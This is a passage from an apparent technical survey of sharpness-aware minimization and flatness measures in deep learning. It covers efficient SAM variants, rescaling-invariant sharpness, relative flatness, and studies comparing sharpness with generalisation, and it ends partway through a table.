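SAM doubles the computation in each training step, so researchers have developed many versions that need less. Some use the full SAM step only part of the time. In SS-SAM, a random draw before each step determines whether to use it, while in AE-SAM the choice depends on the local shape of the loss surface. Other versions perturb the weights at every step but don't compute an extra gradient to find the direction. MSAM takes the direction from momentum, the running average of past gradients that many training programs already keep.

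Ratchatorn and Tanaka propose another direction that requires no extra gradient computation. Their method, EMASAM, keeps a running average of the weights in which recent values count the most. At each step it starts from this average, moves a distance ρ towards the current weights, and computes its only gradient there. They reason that the average is a stable position, so moving from it towards the current weights leads to a less stable one. The finished model uses the averaged weights.

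They compared these methods on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs and a ViT-B/16 trained for 300. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Method | Gradients per step | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 76.45 | 69.16 |
| SAM | 2 | 76.71 | 71.19 |
| SS-SAM | 1.5 on average | 76.64 | 69.58 |
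| AE-SAM | between 1 and 2 | 76.68 | 72.06 |
| MSAM | 1 | 75.83 | 71.59 |
| Weight averaging alone | 1 | 76.51 | 71.04 |
| EMASAM | 1 | 76.87 | 72.00 |

SAM gained only 0.26 points on ResNet-50 and took twice the computation. Foret and colleagues found a similarly small gain of 0.4 points after 100 epochs, and Wang and colleagues found 0.68. With gains this small, differences between the cheaper methods mean little, especially as Ratchatorn and Tanaka report no spread over repeated runs for ImageNet. The vision transformer benefited more, and both AE-SAM and EMASAM did better than SAM on it with less computation.

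Weight averaging alone almost matched SAM on the transformer. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 reached 81.50 per cent with averaging alone, compared with 79.41 with SAM and 82.34 with EMASAM. Much of EMASAM's advantage over ordinary training therefore comes from averaging. The perturbation also contributes, and its direction matters a great deal, since using a random direction reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 to 60.58 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours EMASAM, because its radius of 2.0 came from a search on CIFAR-100, whereas SAM kept its default. Even so, SAM clearly outperformed EMASAM on a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, with 84.05 per cent against 82.96.

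### Using SAM only late in training

Another way to save computation is to start with ordinary training and switch to SAM near the end. Wang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. One network used SAM for all 200 epochs, while another used ordinary training for 160 epochs and SAM for the last 40. Their final accuracies differed only slightly. The late switch requires 240 epochs' worth of gradients, about 1.2 times as much computation as ordinary training, while using SAM throughout requires 400, or twice as much.

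Wang and colleagues take this as support for their argument about slope and curvature. If SAM responds to curvature only when the gradient is small, its early steps should add little. They also cite a 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues that also found SAM to be effective mainly late in training. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with LE-SAM, without the cap on the radius or the final reduction of σ, switching late did substantially worse than using the method throughout. The saving therefore may not carry over to variants of SAM. The test also used only one network and one dataset, so the saving may not hold for ImageNet or transformers.

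### Language models

Results on language are fewer and more mixed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The average score was 77.15 with ordinary training, 77.56 with SAM and 78.01 with tilted SAM. SAM raised the score on some tasks, including MNLI, the largest test of implication, from 79.6 to 81.1. But it lowered the score from 60.65 to 58.84 on RTE, another test of implication, and from 87.72 to 86.42 on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Running SAM for longer left the average almost unchanged, at 77.59.

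Chen and Zhou trained a transformer to translate text and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. XSAM scored 35.63 and SAM 35.30. Chen and Zhou give no score for ordinary training on this task, so the results show a small benefit from XSAM's better direction but don't show whether SAM itself helped.

Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, apply the theory behind SAM to larger language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the words of the better answers more likely. They start from a bound like SAM's, approximate the worst nearby loss by L(w) + ρ‖g‖, and conclude that smaller gradients should improve generalisation. Their method therefore reduces the influence of words,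 or parts of words, that the model chose with little confidence, because these tend to produce large gradients.

On a set of logic puzzles, the score of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights, rose from 0.42 to 0.63. Its average accuracy on questions it answered with tools rose from 13.84 to 27.29 per cent. But Le and colleagues never perturb the weights or compute a second gradient. Their results support weighting words by confidence but do not show whether the SAM update itself would help in this kind of training.

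## Rescaled networks that compute the same function

Every sharpness measure described so far depends on how far the weights move. But in many neural networks, very different weights compute exactly the same function, and their sharpness can differ greatly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this to construct arbitrarily sharp networks that compute the same function as a trained one.

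### The rescaling argument

The argument applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(z, 0). Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of ReLUs by α and dividing all the weights coming out by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The training loss, the test loss and the generalisation gap stay the same too.

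The smallest case is a network with one ReLU, an incoming weight w₁ and an outgoing weight w₂, trained on one example with input 1 and correct output 1. When w₁ is positive, the network outputs w₁w₂ on this example, so the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and all these minima give the same function. The curvature at each minimum is w₂² along w₁ and w₁² along w₂, so the trace of the Hessian is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001).

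Worst-case sharpness has the same problem. With a perturbation radius of ρ = 0.1, it is 0.011 at (1, 1) and about 0.5 at (10, 0.1). The ball around (10, 0.1) contains (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues extend this construction to larger networks by shrinking one layer until its weight vector fits within the radius.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error. This definition fails in another way. The valley w₁w₂ = 1 is infinitely long, and the strip of low loss around it has infinite area, so every minimum in it counts as infinitely flat. Dinh and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer, but they could not construct a similar counterexample for sharpness within a random subspace, which Keskar and colleagues had also measured.

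A second argument is that sharpness depends on the choice of coordinates. If a programmer stores a weight w as u = w/10, the curvature with respect to u is 100 times the curvature with respect to w. A non-linear change of coordinates can make one minimum sharper and another flatter.

This argument refutes the claim that sharpness in the raw weights determines how well a function generalises. It does not show that flat minima generalise badly. It is also consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound, which holds at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) but is looser at (10, 0.1), where ‖w‖² is 100.01 instead of 2. Training with a penalty on large weights would also favour (1, 1).

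### Perturbations in proportion to the weights

One repair is to measure each change relative to the weight it affects. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, do this in adaptive SAM, which replaces the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ with

√( sum of (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ) ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.1, a weight of 10 can move by up to 1, and a weight of 0.1 by up to 0.01. If w₁ in the example grows by a fraction a and w₂ by a fraction b, their product becomes w₁w₂(1 + a)(1 + b), which is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). At either point, the loss rises most when both weights grow by about 7 per cent, which adds 0.011. Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that doesn't change the loss.

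For small changes, measuring them as fractions multiplies each curvature by the squared weight:

| Weights | Curvatures | Trace | Curvature × squared weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.01 and 100 | 100.01 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) explain in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that half the weighted curvature estimates how much deleting the weight would raise the loss. The estimate is exact in the example, where setting either weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5 at both points.

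The algorithm still needs two gradients per step. If T is the diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values and g the gradient, the perturbation is

δ̂ = ρ · T²g/‖Tg‖

At (w₁, w₂) = (10, 0.11), where the output is 1.1, SAM puts nearly all of its perturbation into w₂, which raises the output to 2.1. Adaptive SAM raises each weight by 7 per cent, which raises the output to 1.26.

In practice the invariance is only approximate. To keep the calculation stable, Kwon and colleagues add 0.01 to each absolute value in T, as Ueno and colleagues still do. This doubles the perturbation allowed for a weight of 0.01. The final update also subtracts an ordinary gradient, whose size depends on the scale of the weights, so two equivalent networks can still train differently.

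Adaptive SAM was more accurate than SAM in all 16 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points. These comparisons somewhat favour adaptive SAM, because Kwon and colleagues tuned its radius but took SAM's radius from Foret and colleagues. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 75.79 per cent accuracy with ordinary training, 76.39 with SAM and 76.63 with adaptive SAM, so SAM already gave most of the improvement. Fixing the scale problem therefore usually helps, but with 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomly corrupted, adaptive SAM was less accurate than SAM (67.69 against 69.92 per cent).

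### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, arrive at a similar weighting by asking why flatness should help on new data. They split a network at one layer. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), which the chosen layer multiplies by its weight matrix w. For any matrix A,

(w + wA) · φ(x) = w · (φ(x) + Aφ(x))

A proportional change in the weights has the same effect as a proportional change in the features. If the loss rises little when the weights change this way, it also rises little for inputs whose features are close to those of a training example.

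This helps on new data under two conditions. The training examples must be representative, meaning that small clouds around their features together approximate the distribution of new features. The labels must also be locally constant, so that the right answer does not change within a cloud. At a minimum of the training loss, the generalisation gap is then at most about δ²κ/(2m), where δ is the relative size of the clouds, m is the number of features and κ is the relative flatness:

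κ = sum over all pairs of rows s and t of (w_s · w_t) · trace(H_st)

H_st contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in rows s and t. Despite the name, a low κ means a flat solution. In the two-weight example, κ is 1 for each layer at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

Rescaling whole layers leaves relative flatness unchanged, but rescaling a single neuron can change it. Suppose a layer has one output, two features equal to 1 and two weights equal to 1, and the loss has curvature 1 with respect to the output. Then κ = ‖w‖²·‖φ‖² = 4. Multiplying one feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged but raises κ to about 102. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first dividing each feature by its spread over the data. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) adapts the measure to convolutional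 networks, which are commonly used for images.

The two conditions matter more than the invariance. On artificial data, Petzka and colleagues found that relative flatness stopped correlating with the generalisation gap when labels were not locally constant. This is a serious restriction for regression, where labels normally vary with the input. Their general bound is also weak, because it shrinks with the number of examples n only as n^(−2/(4+m)). With 100 features, halving the bound would take 2⁵² times as much data. They expect real data to be much more favourable than this worst case.

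Evidence on real networks is mixed. Kwon et al. and Petzka et al. report that their measures track the generalisation gap better than ordinary sharpness does, but *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) reports no significant correlation between relative flatness and the gap.

### Measuring distance by the change in outputs

Information geometry measures a change in the weights by its effect on the model's predicted probabilities. The Fisher information matrix gives the size of this effect for small changes in each direction. By this measure, moving along the valley from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) covers no distance, because the function never changes. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that sharpness measured this way is unaffected by smooth changes of parameters that preserve the function.

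However, such a measure can fail to distinguish networks that generalise well from those that generalise badly. For a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared loss, the Fisher matrix on those data equals the Hessian, if one treats the errors as Gaussian noise with variance 1. The curvature per unit of Fisher distance is then 1 for every such network, in every direction that affects its training outputs. Computation is another obstacle. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) omits one information-geometric measure from its experiments because it was infeasible to compute for the networks involved.

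According to *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023), any way of measuring distance, not just the Fisher matrix, gives an invariant flatness if one converts it correctly to the new coordinates. This resolves the objection about storing w as w/10, but it does not resolve the rescaling argument, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinates.

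Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, instead treats all equivalent versions of a network as one point and measures curvature in the space of these points. In the example, only the product p = w₁w₂ remains, and the loss (p − 1)²/2 has curvature 1. One still has to choose how to measure distance in this space. For networks that fit their data perfectly, Miyagawa proves that if stochastic gradient descent with batch size B and learning rate η is stable near a solution, the trace of the Hessian in this space is at most 2B/η. A small trace limits how much the outputs change when the training inputs change slightly, which bounds the test loss if new inputs are close enough to the training ones. An experiment with ten hidden neurons and 25 training examples confirmed the limit of 2B/η but did not test the link to generalisation.

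### A proxy that the function does not determine

To save computation, some researchers replace relative flatness with an upper bound for the last layer of a classifier:

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that the proxy for relative flatness can change while the network's function stays the same. The network multiplies each row of the weight matrix W by the list of features h to get a score for each class, and softmax turns these scores into the predicted probabilities p. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding the same vector to every row of W changes no prediction. It also leaves the exact relative flatness unchanged, but it can make the proxy arbitrarily large.

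For example, take one feature equal to 1 and two classes with weights 0 and 0.693, which give probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The exact relative flatness is 0.107 and the proxy is 0.21. Adding 10 to both weights raises the proxy to 95. Opazo corrects this by subtracting the average row from every row before computing the proxy, which gives the lowest value the proxy can take for that function. This centred proxy equals the exact value in the example, but on small trained transformers it was still more than 100 times too high. The distortion was modest in ordinary training. In five ResNets, the original proxy started about 10 to 12 per cent above the centred one, and the gap then shrank.

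*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) used the proxy to certify that small changes to an input could not raise the loss by more than a chosen amount. Its formula includes curvature but omits slope, which the paper takes to be zero at a minimum, although only the average slope over the training set has to be zero there. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1, two from the second class and one from the first. The best fit is the classifier above, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a second-class example by 0.00232, over 210 times the formula's limit of 0.000011.

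Opazo's corrected limit restores the slope. For a change d in the features,

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + ‖d‖² · D²/8

where g is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between two rows of W. Neither changes when one adds the same vector to every row. If the loss may rise by at most 0.0001, the original formula certifies a distance of 0.030 in the counterexample, and the corrected one 0.00043.

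The corrected limit held in all 71,680 tests on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. It was nearly exact for tiny changes, but typically 38 times too high when the features changed by 1 per cent of their length. It certifies only changes in the features, and covering changes in the image also requires a proven limit on how much the earlier layers magnify a change. Flatness contributes little to the certificate, since the slope accounts for over 99 per cent of the limit in the counterexample.

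### Training networks to be sharp

Scale-free measures avoid the rescaling problem, but they don't show that flatness causes good generalisation. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested the link by rewarding networks for a high value of the proxy for relative flatness, which pushes them towards sharp solutions. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out images) stayed at around 60 per cent, compared with about 78 per cent at best. When they removed the reward partway through training and applied standard regularisation, accuracy recovered. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation.

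However, the experiment changes more than flatness. The factor 1 − ‖p‖² is largest when the network is unsure, so the reward also discourages confident predictions, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks in which both networks made identical predictions, but one had been shifted so that its proxy was 100 times larger. After a single training step with the reward, the predictions differed in every pair. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, the reward again lowered accuracy, by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered once it was removed. Opazo concludes that these results do not settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

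Evidence that relative flatness leads to better generalisation is weaker still. Han and colleagues note that encouraging relative flatness does not substantially improve generalisation. Relative flatness can also change greatly without any change in accuracy. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by factors of up to 50, which makes a classifier more confident without changing the class it predicts. For two classes whose scores differ by 2, with one feature equal to 1, a factor of 10 reduces the exact relative flatness from 0.42 to less than a millionth. They also found that images altered to fool a network often end up in very flat regions, where the network is confidently wrong. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) identify a difficulty besides scale in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. For certain two-layer ReLU networks,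 some of the flattest solutions do not generalise.

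## Studies that compare sharpness with test error

Counterexamples like these prove that flat solutions can generalise badly, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. To find out, researchers have trained many networks and compared the sharpness of each with its performance on new data. Early studies found that flatter networks tended to perform better, but later studies, which used larger models and more varied training methods, mostly did not.

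### Small and large batches

Keskar and colleagues wanted to explain why networks often generalise worse when each gradient comes from a large batch of examples. They trained each of six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, continuing until the loss stopped improving. They repeated every run five times. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and the largest rise in loss they found in a small box around the solution, as a percentage of 1 + L(w).

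| Network and data | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 29 | 707 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 30 | 259 |
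| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 13 | 422 |

The large-batch solutions were sharper and less accurate in all six cases, but the increase in sharpness did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. Sharpness rose about 170-fold on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but only ninefold for the AlexNet-type network on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

Keskar and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise in small-batch gradients, which pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not out of wide ones. To test this, they trained with small batches for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and started a large-batch run from every saved copy. Runs from the first few copies ended in sharp solutions with poor accuracy, while runs from later copies ended in flatter solutions with better accuracy. Large-batch training can therefore settle in a flat valley once small-batch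 training has moved the weights into it.

Another of their experiments counts against sharpness as the cause of the accuracy gap. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored images to the training data, large-batch training became more accurate than small-batch training for both VGG-type networks and fell only 1.1 and 1.5 points short for the other two. Most of the gap had closed, yet the large-batch solutions were still much sharper than the small-batch ones, with sharpness values between 104 and 469.

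Batch size also changes the number of updates. On CIFAR-10, a pass through the data gives about 195 updates with batches of 256, but only ten with batches of a tenth of the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that the gap seemed to persist in Keskar and colleagues' experiments even when training had no time limit. But according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the gap to the small number of updates and eliminated it by adjusting that number.

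### Ranking thousands of networks

Comparing two batch sizes cannot separate sharpness from the other things that batch size affects. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore varied seven settings, with three values for each, and trained the resulting 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because differences in training loss would otherwise have helped to predict the generalisation gap. They then compared how well more than 40 measures predicted the gap.

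The measure of sharpness was the largest change in the weights that kept the training error at or below 10 per cent, with a smaller change meaning a sharper network. In the most successful version, the change to each weight was proportional to the weight's size, as in adaptive SAM.

The study scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A pair of networks agrees if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap. The correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. The best sharpness measure scored 0.48, so about 74 per cent of pairs agreed. The corresponding measure of average sharpness scored 0.37, the size of the weights 0.07 and the number of weights −0.18.

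A pooled score like this can mislead. Jiang and colleagues calculate that ranking networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would score 0.36. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. The table compares these results with a simple rule based on that setting, such as "the higher learning rate gives the smaller gap".

| Setting that differs | τ for sharpness | τ for the rule |
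|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Weight decay (the penalty on large weights) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.59 |

No measure in the study's main comparisons had a higher average than sharpness. But someone who knew only the training settings could have ranked the networks about as well. Jiang and colleagues also calculated how much sharpness adds for someone who already knows up to two of the settings. In the least favourable case, it removed about 5 per cent of the uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger gap, which was more than any other measure they report.

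The study covered only fairly small convolutional networks and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. It also left out data augmentation, because networks trained with it often could not reach a training loss of 0.01.

### Transformers and fine-tuned models

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether the correlation holds for larger models. They focused on adaptive sharpness, which rescaling cannot distort. In their main version, each weight may change by up to a fixed fraction of its size, such as 0.2 per cent, and they computed the worst case on groups of 256 examples. They also repeated the measurements after dividing each network's class scores by their spread, because greater confidence alone can otherwise lower a classifier's sharpness.

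They tested two hypotheses. Under the strong one, sharpness correlates closely with test error. Under the weak one, the flattest models generalise well, though some sharp models may do so too. They found no support for either in three collections of models:

- **Vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** The test error of 56 models ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. Its correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative. Without the adjustment for confidence, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.
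- **CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet.** CLIP is an image model trained on a much larger dataset. Among 72 versions, sharpness did not identify the most accurate on ImageNet. On sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs, the flatter models did consistently worse.
- **BERT models fine-tuned to judge implication.** BERT is a language model, and these 50 versions differed only in their random seed. On one set of unfamiliar sentences, their error ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, but no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

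The learning rate explains the CLIP result. Higher rates produced flatter models, as they usually do, but they also overwrote more of what CLIP had learned from its original data, knowledge that had helped it with unfamiliar images. Flatness and accuracy often rise together when a model is trained from scratch, because a higher learning rate often improves generalisation there, but they can move in opposite directions in fine-tuning.

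Many of the ImageNet models had not fully fitted their training data, so the slope of the loss could have contributed to their measured sharpness. To rule this out, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1 per cent. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, but across all the ResNets the correlation was 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

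A correlation can change sign in this way when a setting shifts the sharpness and test error of whole groups of networks. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 8, 9 and 10 per cent. Three trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 4, 5 and 6 per cent. Within each group, the sharper of any two networks has the higher error, so τ is 1. Across all six networks, the sharper one has the higher error in 6 pairs and the lower error in 9, so τ is −0.2.

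Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that no single sharpness measure can suit all data. They analyse a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling and simplifying assumptions about the data, average sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. A model with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), because its sum is 1 rather than 1.6, but sharper in the worst case, because its maximum is 1 rather than 0.4. Average sharpness is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better when all of them matter about equally. Nobody knows which measure is better suited to a vision transformer on real photographs.

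### Better networks in sharper minima

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, by Mason-Williams and colleagues, makes a more controlled comparison. For each of ten random seeds, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in six ways, with the same initial weights and order of examples. They measured relative flatness (lower values mean flatter solutions), the Fisher–Rao norm, and the average change in loss under small random changes to the weights. The first two measures are designed to withstand rescaling. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with training accuracy calculated from test accuracy and the reported gap.

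| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0 | 100.0 | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 100.0 | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 100.0 | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 100.0 | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 99.0 | 2,903 | 3.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 97.7 | 4,971 | 5.6 |

The flattest networks had the lowest accuracy and the sharpest had the highest. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat solutions, produced sharper ones by these measures. Results on CIFAR-100 were broadly similar. The pattern was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where augmentation raised the Fisher–Rao norm more than fiftyfold but accuracy by only half a point, while SAM alone raised accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered the norm slightly.

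Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, so a demanding task can require a sharp solution. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate two rings of points and then moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed, because the decision boundary had less room.

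Differences in the networks' confidence are a simpler explanation for part of the contrast in the table, because the curvature of the usual classification loss depends on confidence. With two classes, the curvature with respect to the difference between their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It is about 0.0001 when p = 0.9999 and 0.0196 when p = 0.98, almost 200 times as much. The ordinary networks had a training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to p = 0.9999. The augmented networks had fitted their training data less completely, so they would look sharper even if their boundaries were no tighter. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping every network at the same training loss, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues gave every network the same amount of training.

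Relative flatness can mislead when networks differ in confidence, as a test with random labels shows. Networks that had memorised entirely random labels for the CIFAR-10 images had a relative flatness of 47, which made them about 60 times flatter than the augmented networks, which classified 88.6 per cent of test images correctly. The Fisher–Rao norm did separate the two groups, at 283 for the memorising networks and 3.9 for the augmented ones, but the researchers computed it with the true labels, which the memorising networks had never learned to fit.

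Sharper solutions were not always more accurate either. The smallest perturbation radius tested for SAM, ρ = 0.0025, gave a solution that was both flatter and 1.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. Accuracy peaked at 83.5 per cent with ρ = 0.25, where relative flatness was 4,876. With ρ = 0.5, relative flatness was still 4,156, but accuracy fell to 62.9 per cent.

### Flatness and delayed generalisation

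Han and colleagues examine when flatness appears during training. In some tasks, a network memorises its training examples long before it begins to do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. If flatness matters for generalisation, it should appear when the network starts to generalise, not when it finishes memorising.

In one study, researchers trained a small transformer for a million steps on half the examples from a modular arithmetic task, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised the examples and dropped sharply at about the time it began to generalise. Neural collapse, in which a network's internal features for each class gather tightly around a single point, began earlier, during memorisation.

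Han and colleagues acknowledge that timing alone does not establish a cause, so they also intervened. When they penalised neural collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the clusters loosened but accuracy did not change. By contrast, the reward for sharpness described earlier reduced accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On ImageNet-100, a vision transformer reached about 38 per cent with the reward, compared with about 43 per cent at best. After they removed the reward, the measured relative flatness on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.9 as accuracy recovered.

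These experiments suggest that neural collapse is unnecessary, but the case for flatness is weaker. Han and colleagues also prove that once the features have collapsed, relative flatness tends to zero as the last layer's weights grow. Walter and colleagues showed, by rescaling the last layer, that relative flatness can fall without any gain in accuracy.

Opazo repeated the intervention and looked for a true delay, in which a network has memorised its training data but still does much worse on new data than a network trained without the reward. None of five CIFAR-10 runs showed this. Three memorised the data but did not fall ten points behind, and the other two fell ten points behind but had not memorised the data. The reward may therefore have hindered learning in general. Opazo also trained five pairs of networks, keeping the proxy for relative flatness about 100 times higher in one network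 of each pair without changing its predictions. In every pair, both networks began to generalise at the same time.

### How sharper can be better and flatness still matter

Mason-Williams and colleagues and Han and colleagues made different comparisons, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared training methods, and augmentation can improve accuracy by far more than any accompanying change in sharpness reduces it. Han and colleagues kept the method mostly the same and pushed the network towards sharpness. Each method may have its own suitable range of sharpness, and a network may do badly when forced far above that range.

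This would make flatness necessary only relative to a particular way of training. A single limit for all networks is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-18 that reached 90.8 per cent accuracy at a relative flatness of 4,971. However, the figures from the two studies are not directly comparable, because Han and colleagues used the upper bound as a proxy, limited the size of the last layer's weights and fixed the length of the feature vectors while the reward was active.

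The network's confidence may account for much of both results. Augmentation improves accuracy, but it also makes the training task harder, so the network is less certain about its training examples and its measured sharpness rises. Rewarding sharpness also makes the network less certain and sharper, but it does so by working against the training loss, and accuracy falls.

### Changing sharpness and nothing else

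Correlations across trained models are weak evidence that sharpness influences the generalisation gap, because the settings that change sharpness also change generalisation in other ways. The learning rate limits the curvature at which gradient descent can settle, but it also affects which features a network learns or forgets. Batch size changes both the noise in the gradients and the number of updates. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which directly alters many sharpness measures and can also limit overfitting.

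The BERT comparison largely avoids this problem because only the random seed differed between models, and the correlation there was almost zero. But the models all had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test sentences, so their performance on unfamiliar sentences was almost the only difference that sharpness could explain.

A direct test would change sharpness and hold everything else fixed, including the architecture, the data and augmentation, the initial weights, the order of examples, the optimiser and its settings, and the number of updates. The finished networks would also need the same training loss and confidence, and weights of similar size. None of the interventions above meets all these conditions. Mason-Williams and colleagues control the starting point by matching seeds, but augmentation and SAM change much more than sharpness. Han and colleagues' reward affects confidence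 and weight size as well as curvature.

An experiment cannot hold the whole function fixed, because the test error would then be fixed too. A sharpness measure that is unaffected by rescaling can change only if the network moves to a different solution, and usually to a different function. The experimenter must therefore decide which properties of the function to keep constant. A useful control would be a second penalty that changes the network's outputs by a similar amount without making the solution sharper. If accuracy fell equally under both penalties, sharpness would not be the cause.

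A test that tried to make networks flatter could still be hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty may make optimisation harder, or that ordinary training may already reduce the penalised quantity. In the second case, further flattening would bring no benefit even if flatness did help generalisation. Han and colleagues give a similar explanation for why raising sharpness hurt their networks but encouraging flatness brought little improvement.

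## Proven failures of flatness and other explanations of the gains

In small artificial problems, researchers can work out exactly which solutions are flattest. Several have used such problems to prove that flat solutions can generalise badly and that SAM does not always find flat ones. Others have looked for effects of SAM besides flatness that might explain its gains.

### Flattest networks that memorise

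Wen and colleagues studied a task in which each input is a list of d entries, all 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. They used networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a squared loss, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. SAM perturbed the weights separately for each training example. Small changes to the network produced three different outcomes:

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
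|---|---|---|
| ReLUs without biases | Yes | Yes |
| ReLUs with biases | No | No |
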